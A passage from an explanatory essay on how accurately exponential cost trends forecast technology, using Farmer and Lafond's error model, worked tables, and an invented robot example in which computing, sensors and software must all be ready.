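The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1.79. Because the model works in logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of e^1.79, or about 6. The forecaster expects computing to become about 4,400 times cheaper, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 740 and 27,000.

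Dividing the error by the drift (1.79 / 0.4) converts it to about four and a half years. There is again a two-in-three chance that computing would reach the predicted price within four and a half years of the forecast date. If *θ* is 0.63, the error rises to a factor of 12, or a little over six years.

The table repeats the calculation with the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for five technologies, still assuming 30 years of data, a 21-year forecast and no autocorrelation.

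| Technology | Cost halves every | Yearly noise | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 17 months | 0.24 | 4 times | 3 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 18 months | 0.38 | 10 times | 5 years |
| Hard disks | 14 months | 0.32 | 7 times | 3 years |
| Solar modules | 7 years | 0.15 | 2.4 times | 9 years |
| Wind turbines | 17 years | 0.05 | 1.3 times | 7 years |

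Forecasts for fast-improving technologies have larger errors in cost but smaller errors in the date when a given cost will be reached. Farmer and Lafond found that noise (the random variation in yearly improvement) rises about three-quarters as fast as drift (the average rate of improvement). Even a large error in the forecast cost of memory chips therefore equals only a few years of progress. Errors of this size are much smaller than the uncertainty about how much computing a machine needs to match the brain.

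### Forecasts checked after publication

Researchers who run a hindcast can see the whole record while they choose their method. Forecasts published beforehand are therefore a stricter test, but there are fewer of them.

Farmer and Lafond started from a solar module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and expected it to keep falling by about 10 percent a year, to $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 price at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was about 30 percent too high, well within the model's typical error of a factor of two over ten years.

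Other forecasting methods have often done worse than exponential trends. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the large climate-policy models substantially overestimated the future cost of renewable energy in the past, while forecasts based on trends did well.

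Even good forecasting methods can all be wrong in the same direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts for six energy technologies. Every method tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. In their own tests, Farmer and Lafond found the opposite bias in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Progress tended to be slower than the trend, though they had little data at that range.

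The same review reports that researchers fitted an exponential curve to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and that all the chips from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. But four years is a short test of a 44-year trend, and by then adding transistors no longer made programs much faster.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) judged the accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 to be "respectably high". This is some support for planning two or three decades ahead, but little for fitted curves in particular, because a forecaster can correctly predict that a capability will exist without extrapolating anything.

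### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes constant drift, so a forecast can fail badly when a physical limit ends the trend, as happened with clock speed. Farmer and Lafond reply that their data include several such breaks, so the measured errors already reflect them. They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test well. This suggests most trends are fairly stable, and that a forecaster should prefer a long record to the last few years. On this evidence, Moravec's 12-month doubling, which held only in the 1990s, would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

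But allowing for the average break in a trend doesn't help much with forecasting a particular technology. Someone who knew in 2003 that supply voltages could hardly fall any further had a good reason to doubt the clock-speed trend, and the formula doesn't take that knowledge into account.

A trend can also continue while the quantity it measures becomes less useful. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from a stand-alone transistor of earlier decades, though both count as one unit. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with television sets, whose quality improved as their price fell. Robot builders face the same problem when pixels get cheaper but cameras work no better in the dark.

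The choice of technologies matters at least as much. Nagy and colleagues required ten unbroken years of published cost and production figures, which excludes products that fail early. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear power. Nuclear power had become about 14 percent more expensive each year. Removing these is reasonable in a study of technologies that are improving, but a forecaster in 2005 could not have known which technologies would later be removed. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their similar collection probably has "a strong sample bias".

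The 53 remaining technologies are also an odd sample for judging robots. Thirty-nine are chemicals, many from a book published in 1972. Only four are electronic hardware, and none is software. The evidence is thinnest for long forecasts, because a 20-year test needs 26 years of data and only nine of the technologies have that much. Those nine allow 121 such tests, 54 of them on American milk. Farmer and Lafond found that their overall results change little when every technology gets equal weight. Still, their formula is much better tested at five or ten years than at the 21 years from 2005 to 2026.

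### When a machine needs several things at once

If a robot needs computing, sensors and software, and none can stand in for another, it can't be built until all three are good enough. In the table's invented example, each input improves at a steady rate, but nobody knows exactly how much improvement the robot needs.

| Input | Improvement needed | Doubling time | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 times (10 to 1,000) | 2 years | 13 years (7 to 20) |
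| Sensor range | 4 times (3 to 5) | 8 years | 16 years (13 to 19) |
| Software reliability | 100 times (1 to 10,000) | 20 months | 11 years (0 to 22) |
| Whole robot | | | 16 years (13 to 22) |

On the central estimates, sensors will be ready last, although they need only two doublings. If computing doubled every year instead of every two, it would be ready after 7 years, but the robot would still take 16. Software has the earliest central estimate, but its threshold is by far the least certain, so its range extends to the latest date. A forecaster who studied only computing, which has the best data, would learn almost nothing about when the robot will arrive.

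Uncertainty also pushes the combined date back. If each of the three inputs independently has an even chance of being ready by year 16, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. For an even chance of a complete robot, each input needs a 79 percent chance of being ready. If each date has a standard error of five years, the inputs reach that level about four years later. The delay is smaller if the inputs tend to run early or late together, as they might when one surge of investment pays for all of them.

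Wind power has the same problem. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. In solar power, the costs of modules and of the rest of construction have both fallen by about 12 percent a year, and the forecast for 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour. The $35 limit for wind is a prediction, and easier installation could lower it. But anyone who extended the turbine trend alone would already have overestimated how fast wind farms were getting cheaper.

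The wind example also suggests that progress in one part can hold back another. Turbines became cheaper per unit of power partly because they got bigger, but bigger turbines are harder to install. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) describes a mathematical model in which changing one component also changes the cost of the components connected to it. In this model, components improve more slowly when more of them have to change together, and the slowest one eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves.

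However, engineers can often substitute one input for another. Stanley's builders did this in 2005 by using a camera and a learning program to look beyond the range of the lasers. In the invented example, suppose that better image processing lets the robot manage with twice the original sensor range instead of four times, but doubles the computing it needs. Sensors would then be ready after 8 years and computing after 15, so the robot would be ready one year sooner. If the robot drove more slowly, it could manage with the shorter range and no extra computing, and would be ready after 13 years.

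Designers can also make the machine's task easier, as Waymo did by limiting where its cars drive and giving them remote help. Where substitution is easy, a forecast based on the slowest-improving input will predict too late a date. But substitution has limits, since no program can recover light that never reached the sensor, and each substitute has its own drawbacks.
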